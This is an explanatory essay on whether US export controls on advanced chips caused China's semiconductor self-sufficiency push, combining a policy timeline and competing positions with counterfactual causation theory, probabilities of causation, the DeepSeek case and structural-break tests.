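# How to judge whether a policy caused a rival's technological push: the case of China's chips and US export controls

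## What did China and the United States do, and what is in dispute?

The United States restricts the sale of advanced computer chips, and of the machines that make them, to China. China has spent two decades trying to make more of its own. Companies, officials and researchers disagree about how far the American restrictions explain this effort. Some hold that the restrictions set it off or sped it up, others that China would have made it anyway. The same question arises whenever one country denies a technology to another and the other starts building it, and the order of events alone is not enough to answer it.

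### Chips and the machines that make them

A chip, or semiconductor device, is a small piece of silicon with up to billions of tiny electronic switches that store data or do arithmetic. Manufacturers label their production processes in nanometres. The number is now more a trade label than a measurement, but a lower number generally means more switches in the same area and more arithmetic for the same electricity. Cars and washing machines mostly use chips made with older, "mature" processes.

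AI needs the newest ones. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of linked chips, and larger training runs have tended to yield more capable models, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. They then need more chips to run the finished model for its users. The historian Chris Miller, in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), describes US officials following the scaling laws closely before they wrote their 2022 rules. A developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, at the price of more electricity and larger data centres, according to FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025). (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington research institute that supports the controls.)

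Only a handful of firms can build the machinery for making advanced chips. The critical step is lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines, which cost more than $100 million each. A government can therefore try to hold another country back by withholding finished chips or the tools for making them, and the United States has done both.

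### Export controls, the Entity List and the self-sufficiency rate

Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries, firms or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls discussed here. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) sorts controls by what triggers them: the item itself (such as a chip above a set performance), the buyer's identity, or the buyer's intended use. Some rules also cover goods made abroad. If a factory in Taiwan uses certain American technology or software, its products can fall under US jurisdiction. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this provision as central to the 2022 rules. CSIS is a Washington research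 institute whose researchers have taken more than one side in this dispute.

When exports require a licence, BIS reviews each application under a stated policy, so the requirement is not quite a ban. The policy may be a "presumption of denial", meaning that the applicant should expect a refusal, or case-by-case review. A lot of what newspapers have called tightening or loosening is a switch between these two policies.

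The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which BIS often refuses. An American firm that can freely sell a part to an unlisted Chinese company needs a licence to sell the same part to a listed one.

The self-sufficiency rate is the share of a country's purchases of a product that its own firms supply. If Chinese buyers spend $100 billion on chips in a year and Chinese firms supply $30 billion of them, the rate is 30%. The rate is hard to measure because it's not always clear which chips to count as Chinese. Some chips made in China come from foreign-owned factories, so counting by location gives a higher rate than counting by ownership. Conversely, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group Huawei designed the Ascend 910 AI chip, but the Taiwanese company TSMC was manufacturing it in 2019, according to the Information Technology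 and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025).

Self-sufficiency rates also differ by product. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell put domestic chips at about 30% of Chinese consumption in 2025, far below the official goal of 70%, and domestic chipmaking equipment at 35% of the Chinese market that year. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has told Xi Jinping that a network of more than 2,000 companies will bring the whole chip supply chain above 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. A figure for "China's self-sufficiency" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the product and the counting rule.

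### The sequence of events

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | China | Adopted a long-range science plan calling for self-sufficiency in chip technology |
| 2014 | China | Set up a national chip fund, the "Big Fund" |
| 2015 | China | Published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with targets for replacing imports |
| April 2018 | US | Cut off the telecoms firm ZTE from American suppliers |
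| May 2019 | US | Put Huawei on the Entity List |
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocked, under US pressure, the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker |
| December 2020 | US | Put SMIC on the Entity List |
| 7 October 2022 | US | Restricted advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China as a whole |
| October 2023, December 2024 | US | Tightened the 2022 controls |
| January 2025 | US | Issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule; announced in May that it would not enforce it |
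| April to July 2025 | US | Halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again |
| September to November 2025 | US | Extended restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, then suspended the extension |
| January 2026 | US | Moved sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review |
| 31 May 2026 | US | Stated that Chinese-owned firms abroad also need licences |
| 16 November 2026 | US | Issued a rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres |

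China's plans from before April 2018 were public. The 2006 plan started state "mega projects" for chips, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The 2014 fund and Made in China 2025 supported the same aim with money and targets.

The American measures of 2018 to 2020 targeted individual companies. ZTE had violated US sanctions by selling Iran equipment containing US chip technology. It pleaded guilty and paid a $1.2 billion fine in March 2017, but then broke the terms of its settlement, and in 2018 the United States cut off its supply of American chips. According to Gregory Allen's 2023 CSIS paper, *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, ZTE could not build its products without those chips, so its factories stopped, and within months a profitable company faced bankruptcy. President Trump then rescued it at Xi's personal request. The United States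 added the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua to the Entity List later in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. A separate 2023 CSIS paper explains that concern about Huawei began with its 5G networks and later extended to its chip design and manufacturing.

Before 2022, US export controls depended mostly on whether the buyer or the use was military, and they let China advance as long as it stayed some distance behind. In October 2022 the Biden administration applied restrictions to China as a whole. Allen writes that it also meant to keep the performance thresholds fixed, rather than raise them every few years as its predecessors had, so that China's gap with the rest of the world would widen as technology elsewhere advanced. Japan and the Netherlands announced related controls in March 2023.

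Since then the US has both tightened and loosened its controls, sometimes within one year. Sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the American limits, stopped in April 2025 and resumed about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200 in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In July, however, a senior Commerce official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026).

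The dates of some steps are less firm than they look in a table. The guidance of 31 May 2026 covers any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) presented it as closing a gap, but lawyers who spoke to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, considered it more a clarification than a new restriction. The rule on affiliates is not currently in force, because BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

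Chinese developers can get round the controls without any shipment to China by renting time on American chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre. The November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring sellers to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the rule on 16 November, it took effect on the 19th, and it also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face new licence requirements because BIS thinks that chips sold there are more likely to end up elsewhere.

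### Three positions

**The controls backfired by spurring China.** Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. He said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so Huang had a commercial interest in opposing them, but people who don't sell chips agree with him. ITIF argued that blocking the H20 would speed up China's effort to build its own industry.

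Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell give the most developed version of this argument. They accept that the drive is old, but they argue that the behaviour of Chinese customers changed. For decades the government had pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were better. Once those companies risked losing foreign supply overnight, they had their own reason to switch, and Chinese chipmakers gained customers.

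**China was already committed to technological self-reliance, so the 2022 controls added little to its will.** FDD holds that Xi's demand for self-reliance predates the chip controls and "is not a response to U.S. policy". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argues in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* that selling China better chips would not slow an effort that has been running for well over a decade. Allen reports that a senior US official, rating how hard Beijing was trying to remove American technology before October 2022 on a scale of one to ten, said "China was already an eleven."

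Allen and FDD agree about 2022 but disagree about what came before it. FDD attributes none of China's drive to Washington. Allen argues that the decisive moment was April 2018, when the ZTE ban turned chips from a "nice to have" aim of economic policy into an urgent matter of national security. On this account, an American export control was a large part of the cause, though an earlier one than most people have in mind. Someone who says that "the controls" did or did not drive China may mean those of 2018 or those of 2022, and evidence about one can be useless for judging the other.

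**The controls slowed China, whatever their effect on its determination.** Miller judges that the restrictions on chipmaking tools have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking and kept the country a marginal producer of AI chips. He does not claim the same for Chinese AI models, which he found highly competitive in mid-2025. FDD agrees about the tools and adds that the controls raise the cost of Chinese AI and delay it. Allen writes in the CSIS paper on DeepSeek and Huawei that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" the Chinese effort.

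These positions overlap. FDD holds that China was already committed to its push and that the controls slowed it. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell concede that the controls cut China's access to the best chips in the short run, but doubt that the advantage will last. The sharpest disagreement is over whether any extra effort the controls prompted will eventually outweigh China's loss of access to machines.

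### What the answer decides

A country that dominates a supply chain can cut off a rival, but doing so gives the rival a reason to become independent. Allen acknowledges this trade-off but argues that by 2022 the United States had already suffered most of the harm. In his view, China was going to pursue independence whatever it took, so holding back would not have dissuaded it, and the sensible aim was to make the effort fail. Huang's camp assumes instead that Chinese companies would still rather buy American. On that view, selling to them keeps them dependent, and each new restriction pushes them towards Huawei.

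Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compare two US policies in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China. They estimate how many times more computing power the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese firms can use. Under a transactional policy, which lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies, the ratio is 5 to 1 if China's own chip production grows slowly and 3 to 1 if it grows fast. Under strict enforcement, with H200 licences withdrawn, it is 17 to 1 with slow growth and 5 to 1 with fast growth.

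If Chinese production will grow at the same pace whatever Washington does, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead, whether that pace is fast or slow. But if strict enforcement makes production grow fast, and the softer, transactional policy would have kept it slow, the US lead in 2030 is 5 to 1 under both policies. The United States would then have given up the sales for a larger lead only in the years before 2030. The estimates for 2027 are 12 to 1 under enforcement and 7 to 1 under the transactional policy.

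People also disagree about how much those years in between matter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and many others who favour tighter controls think AI systems may soon build their own successors, which could make a short lead decisive. Huang and others who want looser controls see that as another ordinary step in AI development.

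## What does it mean to say that a policy caused a rival's push?

Saying that US export controls caused China's push, meaning its sustained effort to build chips at home, implies that without the controls China would have tried less hard, or later, or not at all. What would have happened without the policy, if everything before it had been the same, is called the counterfactual.

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. In its simplest form, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. We can imagine many histories in which a given event is missing, so Lewis needed a rule for choosing among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that he chose the history closest to our own. That history usually matches ours until just before the event, when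 a small change prevents it.

The proper test is to take China as it stood on 6 October 2022, with its chip fund, its targets and its experience of the ZTE ban, remove the export controls issued the next day, and work out what would have followed. This rules out arguing that Washington would have held back only if China had looked less threatening, and that a less threatening China would have spent less on chips anyway. Lewis called that kind of reasoning backtracking.

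Statisticians have a notation for the same idea. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out a version that Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s. Each unit u, such as a patient or a country, has two potential outcomes, Y_t(u) if it gets the treatment t and Y_c(u) if it gets the alternative c. The effect of the treatment on that unit is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Here u is China, t might be the 2022 controls, and Y might be Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Since China did get the controls, nobody can observe Y_c(u), so any estimate of their effect requires an estimate of Y_c(u). Holland calls the inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference.

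Holland also writes that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer makes the same point by giving causal claims four parts, so that one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. Suppose Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake rather than leaving the shop empty-handed made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not. We can't say whether the theft caused her illness until we specify what she would have done instead.

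### Which policy, and instead of what?

People who say that "the controls" drove China's chip push rarely say what the United States would have done instead. In one alternative, it never issues the October 2022 rules but keeps the ZTE and Huawei sanctions as they were. In another, it imposes no sanctions on Chinese chip and telecoms firms from April 2018 onward.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that China's actual effort in 2024 was 95 on some index, and that it would have been 90 with the ZTE and Huawei sanctions but no 2022 controls, and 60 with no sanctions since 2018. Then the 2022 controls added 5 points, and American sanctions as a whole added 35. Two analysts who both talk about "the controls" can therefore report very different effects while agreeing on all the facts.

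Gregory Allen's CSIS paper on chipmaking equipment describes something close to this pattern. Allen treats the ZTE ban as the turning point and suggests that by 2022 the interest of China's government and chipmakers in local equipment had little room left to grow. The memory-chip maker YMTC, for example, began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, a campaign that took up more than 800 full-time staff at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, so the company was acting on fear of future ones. The campaign would have gone ahead without the 2022 rules, but YMTC might never have started it if the sanctions of 2018 to 2020 had been absent too. A counterfactual that removes a rule but keeps the expectation of it can therefore make the rule look less important than it was.

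American officials cannot choose either alternative today. They can still choose between stricter and looser enforcement, the two policies that Rhodium Group compared. The 2022 controls could have had a large effect on China's push even if tightening them further would now add nothing.

### Aims, money, activity and results

The outcome needs the same care as the policy. A push has at least four parts that can move separately.

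| Outcome | What it covers | A Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | The goals that governments and firms set | A 2015 target of 50% local equipment for 90 to 32 nanometre processes before 2020 |
| Money | Subsidies, investment, research budgets | $1.3 billion of state support in 2021 for Naura, an equipment maker |
| Activity | What firms do: hiring, building, changing suppliers | YMTC's campaign from 2019 |
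| Results | What firms can make and sell | Setbacks in memory chips and smartphone chip design after early US controls |

"Caused" can also mean several things. A policy started a push if there would have been none without it, and sped it up if the push would otherwise have come later or more slowly. It redirected the push if a similar effort would otherwise have gone to different ends, and hindered it if the effort would otherwise have achieved more. Several of these can be true at once, of different outcomes. Allen thinks that the controls probably left total demand for chipmaking equipment on its existing path, since that depends on how many chips the whole world buys. But China bought fewer advanced tools and more old ones, and the advanced ones went to other countries. Chinese firms turned from racing towards the newest processes to building as much capacity as possible in mature ones.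 This is redirection of activity, from which little can be inferred about aims.

Allen distinguishes wanting to localise (to replace foreign products with domestic ones) from localising faster. Allen finds strong evidence that the controls increased the desire of both the government and companies to build up local equipment makers, but writes that faster localisation "depends upon more than just desire". Before October 2022, foreign equipment companies trained Chinese customers, installed and repaired machines, and sometimes did research for them on advanced processes. Chinese toolmakers could also buy American components. The 2022 rules cut off much of this. For example, if controls raise a country's effort by 20% but make each unit of effort 30% less productive, its results fall by 16%, since 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84.

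On this reading, the sanctions of 2018 to 2020 helped China's equipment makers the most, because they raised demand for local tools and left foreign help mostly available. Allen calls this a plausible story that the data cannot confirm. Equipment makers' research spending grew somewhat more slowly after 2021, which fits this story but also fits one in which their customers were hoarding foreign machines. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, whose argument about frightened customers appeared earlier, could fairly object that desire is itself one of the means. A toolmaker improves by selling machines to factories and hearing what goes wrong with them, and before the sanctions few Chinese factories wanted to try out local machines. Allen's distinction still holds, but the question becomes how much of the lost help the new customers can make up for.

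### What controls do, and what these controls did

The questions "Do export controls push rivals towards self-sufficiency?" and "Did the 2022 controls cause China's push?" need different evidence, even though the second looks like a more detailed version of the first.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, explain the difference through a lawsuit. More than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and, separately, that it caused theirs. The court found the general claim unproven for the three lower doses and left it open for the 80 milligram dose. In the two individual cases the plaintiffs had picked, it found no proof that Lipitor had caused the diabetes. Even good evidence on the general claim would not have settled those two cases, because some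 people who take a harmful drug would have fallen ill anyway.

A government deciding whether to restrict a new technology needs to know what tends to happen with and without such a restriction. Holland wanted statisticians to concentrate on this kind of question, which randomised experiments answer well when they are possible. Assigning credit or blame for something that has already happened is harder. Dawid and Musio point out that in such a case the events are known. The woman took the drug and has diabetes, and Washington imposed the controls and China is building chips. The uncertainty is about whether one caused the other, which depends on what would have happened otherwise, and no one can observe that. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, treats both kinds of question with a single mathematical model, while Dawid and Musio think that only questions of blame need counterfactuals.

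Much of the argument over China mixes up whether export controls usually spur rivals with whether they spurred China. Even if controls usually do, they may not have spurred China, which had a plan for self-sufficiency twelve years before the ZTE ban. And if the 2022 controls added nothing to China's determination, that would be weak evidence about how controls affect a country that had not yet decided to become self-sufficient.

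### How probable is it that the policy was necessary?

Blame can be expressed as a probability. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) define the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. In the Chinese case, it is the probability that the push would not have happened without the controls, given that both happened.

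Let p₁ be the probability of a push with controls and p₀ the probability of one without. If the controls did not land mainly on countries already more (or less) inclined to push, Tian and Pearl show that the probability of necessity lies between two bounds:

lower bound = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, or zero if that is negative

upper bound = the smaller of p₁ and (1 − p₀), divided by p₁

Take p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.6. The lower bound is 0.3/0.9, about 0.33, and the upper bound is 0.4/0.9, about 0.44.

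Suppose that, of 100 imaginary countries, 90 would make a technological push under export controls and 60 would do so without them. At most 60 of the 90 would have pushed anyway, so at least 30 needed the controls. Only 40 countries would have stayed idle without controls, so at most 40 of the 90 needed them. The exact number depends on how many countries the controls would discourage from pushing. It is 30 if they discourage none and 40 if they discourage 10.

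Tian and Pearl call that last assumption monotonicity. It is reasonable for aims, since a government that loses its foreign supply rarely becomes less concerned about supply. It is a bad assumption for results, because the controls are meant to make some Chinese projects fail.

The assumption about which countries get controls is even harder to defend, since the United States restricted China partly because China was already trying to catch up. Suppose the countries it restricts would have pushed with probability 0.8 without controls, and the countries it leaves alone push with probability 0.6. Comparing the two groups still gives a lower bound of 0.33. But if controls discourage no country from pushing, only 10 of every 90 restricted countries that pushed would not have done so without controls, and the true probability of necessity is 0.11.

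Then there is the matter of where 0.9 and 0.6 come from. In the Lipitor case an expert could count patients. To apply the count to one woman, Dawid and Musio have to assume that she resembles the patients in the data. There is no set of a hundred Chinas, half of them under chip controls, so the inputs are judgements by whoever is doing the sum. With p₁ at 0.9, different judgements about p₀ give very different answers:

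| Probability of a push without controls | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Someone who agrees with FDD that China's drive owes nothing to Washington starts near the top row or above it, while someone who agrees with Jensen Huang starts further down. They disagree about the value of p₀, which the formula cannot settle. Without monotonicity, the formula supports saying that the controls were "probably" necessary only if they more than doubled the chance of a push, because only then does the lower bound exceed one half. Courts have often used the same threshold of doubled risk to decide legal responsibility.

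More knowledge can narrow the bounds on the probability of causation. Dawid and Musio show how to do this with data on further variables, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does it with incomplete knowledge of which variables affect which. For a single country, the extra knowledge is mostly records of who decided what and why. An analyst can revise a judgement by asking how much more probable each record is under one explanation than under another.

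Some statisticians doubt that there is a definite fact about whether China would have pushed without the controls. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Pearl holds that any model with chance in it can be made deterministic by adding enough unobserved variables, and Dawid denies this. If Pearl is right, China either would or would not have pushed without the controls, but if Dawid is right, there may only have been a chance that it would. Even then, the controls could have caused the push on Lewis's later view, which allows that an event can cause another by making it much more likely, even if the second might have happened anyway.

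### When more than one cause was enough

The "but for" test runs into difficulty when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it has two or more causes, each enough to bring it about. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie 1965) uses the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have burned the house down. Nor was it sufficient, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient. Mackie argues that when the experts call the short circuit the cause, they also imply that no other sufficient set was present. If somebody had knocked over the stove at the same moment, their claim would be false.

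Sanctions fit the first part of Mackie's account well, because a ban alone cannot build a chip factory. That also takes engineers, existing chipmakers and a state willing to pay, which China's earlier plans had helped to supply. Those plans were plainly enough to explain China's aims, since self-sufficiency in chips was official policy in 2006. It is much less clear that they were enough to explain its activity. If Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell are right that Chinese customers switched only out of fear, the plans and the sanctions were two parts of one sufficient set of causes, and neither was sufficient alone.

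Pre-emption is a different problem, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, Suzy breaks the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it without her throw. The ZTE ban may be like Suzy's rock. If Washington had spared ZTE in April 2018, the listing of Huawei thirteen months later might have alarmed Beijing just as much. An analyst who imagines removing American measures one at a time could conclude each time that China would have acted anyway, and so find that none of them mattered.

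There are two ways to deal with a spare cause. One is to imagine removing all the measures together. The other is to follow the actual chain of events. Philosophers who represent causes as systems of equations do this by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock hit nothing, then removing Suzy's throw. The bottle now stays whole, so her throw counts as a cause. A historian does something similar by looking at which event the speeches, budgets and orders responded to.

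A policy's effect is often best described as a change in timing. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Hardly anyone would say that the rain caused the fire, but it did cause the delay. Dawid and Musio make the same observation about death. Everyone dies eventually, so the useful question about an exposure such as smoking is whether it makes death come sooner. If China was always going to build its own chip industry, it makes more sense to ask how many years the controls brought it forward than whether they caused it. The answer can be negative, which would mean the controls delayed it.

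The effect will also differ from one product to the next. Suppose, using invented dates, that China gets its own mature chipmaking tools in 2027, when without the controls it would have got them in 2030, and its own extreme ultraviolet machines in 2035 instead of 2032. The controls would then have brought the mature tools forward by three years and delayed the extreme ultraviolet machines by three. Readers of a claim in this form at least know what to look for.

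### Which imagined histories are usable?

Counterfactuals have a poor reputation among historians, partly because they are easy to shape to suit an argument. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that leaders defend their policies by claiming that other choices would have led to disaster. American officials can always say that China would have caught up sooner without the controls, and Nvidia can always say that China would have kept buying its chips.

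Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, borrows a test called cotenability from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The imagined change must be compatible with the other facts that the argument relies on. A critic can therefore object by showing that removing the controls would have forced some other change that would have affected China's push. It does not matter whether the imagined change could actually have happened. Even if Washington was bound to restrict China sooner or later, the effect of the restrictions would be the same.

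Fearon expects small causes, such as single policy decisions, to pass this test more easily than big ones such as nationalism. Leaders often consider several options, so we can imagine them choosing differently with little else changed. A world without the October 2022 rules is fairly easy to imagine in this way. A world without any sanctions since 2018 is harder, because the same administration was starting a trade war with China, and a White House that spared ZTE and Huawei might also have had a different tariff policy. Removing the rivalry between the United States and China would change so much that we couldn't conclude anything definite.

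An event can pass the test without being an interesting cause. Fearon discusses Pascal's remark that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, she might not have captivated Antony, and Western history would have gone differently. Similarly, if ZTE had never sold equipment to Iran, there might have been no ban in 2018 and less alarm in Beijing, yet nobody would explain China's chip industry by Iran's demand for telecoms equipment. Fearon suggests that a cause should make the outcome more likely than the many others that could have followed, not just happen to lie on the path to it. Cutting a country off from a technology plausibly makes a push to develop it more likely in this way.

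In 1996, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals, and the philosopher Virmajoki's *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) discusses each one. A good counterfactual specifies exactly what changes and which outcome is at issue. Its steps are compatible with each other and with the change. It changes as little well-established history as possible, and it agrees with accepted theory and known statistical patterns. Its principles also have consequences that can be checked elsewhere.

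The last criterion, projectability, raises some doubt about Huang's argument, which assumes that a country that can buy a technology freely will feel less need to make it. If so, China should have stayed dependent where nobody restricted sales. But Allen points to solar cells and electric cars, where the United States applied no controls and China now dominates or competes with the best. These cases count against the assumption as a general rule, though it could still hold for chips, which are far harder to make. Allen also warns against drawing quick conclusions from such comparisons.

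Virmajoki is sceptical of some of the criteria. A far-fetched change can still identify a real cause, and theories of society seldom make predictions clear enough to test. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own preferred counterfactuals, but Virmajoki would rather map the histories that competing theories allow than insist on one. For the Chinese case, that means stating which theory of Chinese decision-making an estimate assumes, since an analyst who thinks Xi Jinping sets the pace and one who thinks customers do will imagine different counterfactual histories after 2022.

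### Did chip limits make DeepSeek efficient?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to leading American models. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. It trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed with slower links between chips to fit under the 2022 limits. Many commentators concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become efficient.

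The claim more or less specifies a policy, but it is vague about the alternative and the outcome. For example, the alternative could be that DeepSeek was free to buy as many H100s as it could afford, and the outcome could be its training methods.

The claim that export controls started DeepSeek's work on efficiency is hard to defend. Every AI developer wants to train models for less money, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave another reason to pursue efficiency in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He estimated that China's best developers needed about twice the computing power of the world's best to get the same result because their methods were less efficient, and that their less efficient use of data roughly doubled the requirement again. A company that far behind would have worked on efficiency under any export policy.

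Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed the "sped up" version in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of given ability was already falling about fourfold a year, and judged that V3 was at best on that trend. If so, there was no speed-up to attribute to the controls. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, so Amodei had reasons to play the achievement down, but the argument is of the right kind because it compares V3 with what would have been expected anyway. OpenAI suggested a further cause of the low cost, saying it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

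"Redirected" has the best evidence. The H800's links carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100's, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around this limit by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that with H100s DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimisations of this sort. Other methods are weaker evidence of redirection. For example, DeepSeek's technique for reducing the memory a model needs while running is useful on any chip, and the H800 has as much memory as the H100.

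Liang complained that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Taken literally, this means the controls held the company back, though people who think the controls backfired often quote it as proof that scarcity breeds invention. The controls could have led DeepSeek's engineers to find cleverer ways for chips to communicate and still have left the company with weaker models than it would have built with all the H100s it wanted.

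## Do China's spending and output figures change course when controls arrive?

Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 by comparing its cost with an existing trend. Analysts can do the same for China's whole chip industry. They plot the trend in a yearly figure, such as spending on chipmaking machines, up to the year of a policy, extend it, and measure how far later figures depart from it. Statisticians call this an interrupted time series.

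### The trend, the jump and the change of slope

The usual equation has four numbers to estimate:

ln Y_t = a + b·t + c·D_t + d·(t − T)·D_t + e_t

Y_t is spending in year t, and ln is the natural logarithm, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. T is the year of the policy. D_t is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards, so the terms with c and d apply only once the policy arrives. The old trend is a + b·t, and its extension beyond T is the baseline. The number c measures a jump at T, d measures a change in yearly growth, and e_t is the gap between the actual figure and the line in year t. A computer picks a, b, c and d to minimize the sum of the squared gaps. If c is 0.10 and d is 0.05, spending three years after the policy is 0.10 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.25 above the baseline in logarithms, or 28% above it in dollars.

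The baseline estimates the counterfactual well only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else important changed at about the same time.

Using logarithms matters a great deal because steady percentage growth can look like a boom on an ordinary chart. Suppose a series starts at 10 and grows 30% every year, with no policy of any kind: 10, 13, 16.9, 22.0, 28.6, 37.1, and so on. It rises by 3 in the first year and by 8.6 in the fifth. An analyst who fits a straight line to the first five values will predict 45.7 for year 8, but the actual value is 81.6. If a government had imposed export controls in year 5, the analyst would credit them with the extra 36. In logarithms the series rises by 0.262 every year, so a straight line fits it exactly and there is no change to credit to the controls.

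It is easy to make this mistake with real charts. In *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking*, a staff note for the US Federal Reserve, Caines, Jeon and Quijano (2025) write that Chinese spending on chip plants and equipment has "accelerated rapidly", next to a chart in billions of dollars. Spending has certainly grown, but that doesn't mean its growth rate has risen.

### Testing for a break

A structural break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series that chance does not explain. The economist Gregory Chow published the best-known test in 1960. It applies when the analyst has fixed the date beforehand. Fit one line to all n years and call the sum of its squared misses S. Then fit one line to the years before the date and another to the years after, with sums S₁ and S₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they fit better than luck would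 allow:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

Here k is the number of coefficients in each line, which is 2 for a level and a slope. A large F is evidence of a break.

The Chow test assumes that the break date was chosen without looking at the data, so its usual threshold is too low for someone who picked 2018 after noticing a bend in the chart. Donald Andrews's 1993 test computes F for every possible date and compares the largest value with a higher threshold, because a search over many dates will turn up some large value by luck. In the standard large-sample case with two coefficients, the threshold rises from 3.0 to about 5.9. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks at unknown dates. Their procedure finds the set of dates that minimizes the sum of squared errors, then tests whether each additional break significantly improves the fit.

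With a dozen yearly figures, none of these tests can detect much. Suppose there are six years on each side of a policy, growth was 30% a year before it, and a typical year is about 20% off trend, roughly as in China's equipment spending. The test on d then has an even chance of detecting a change only if growth rises to about 52%. It would usually miss a rise to 40%, even though that would be a very big effect. Monthly figures add data points but little information, because a chip boom lasts many months and each month's figure mostly repeats the last.

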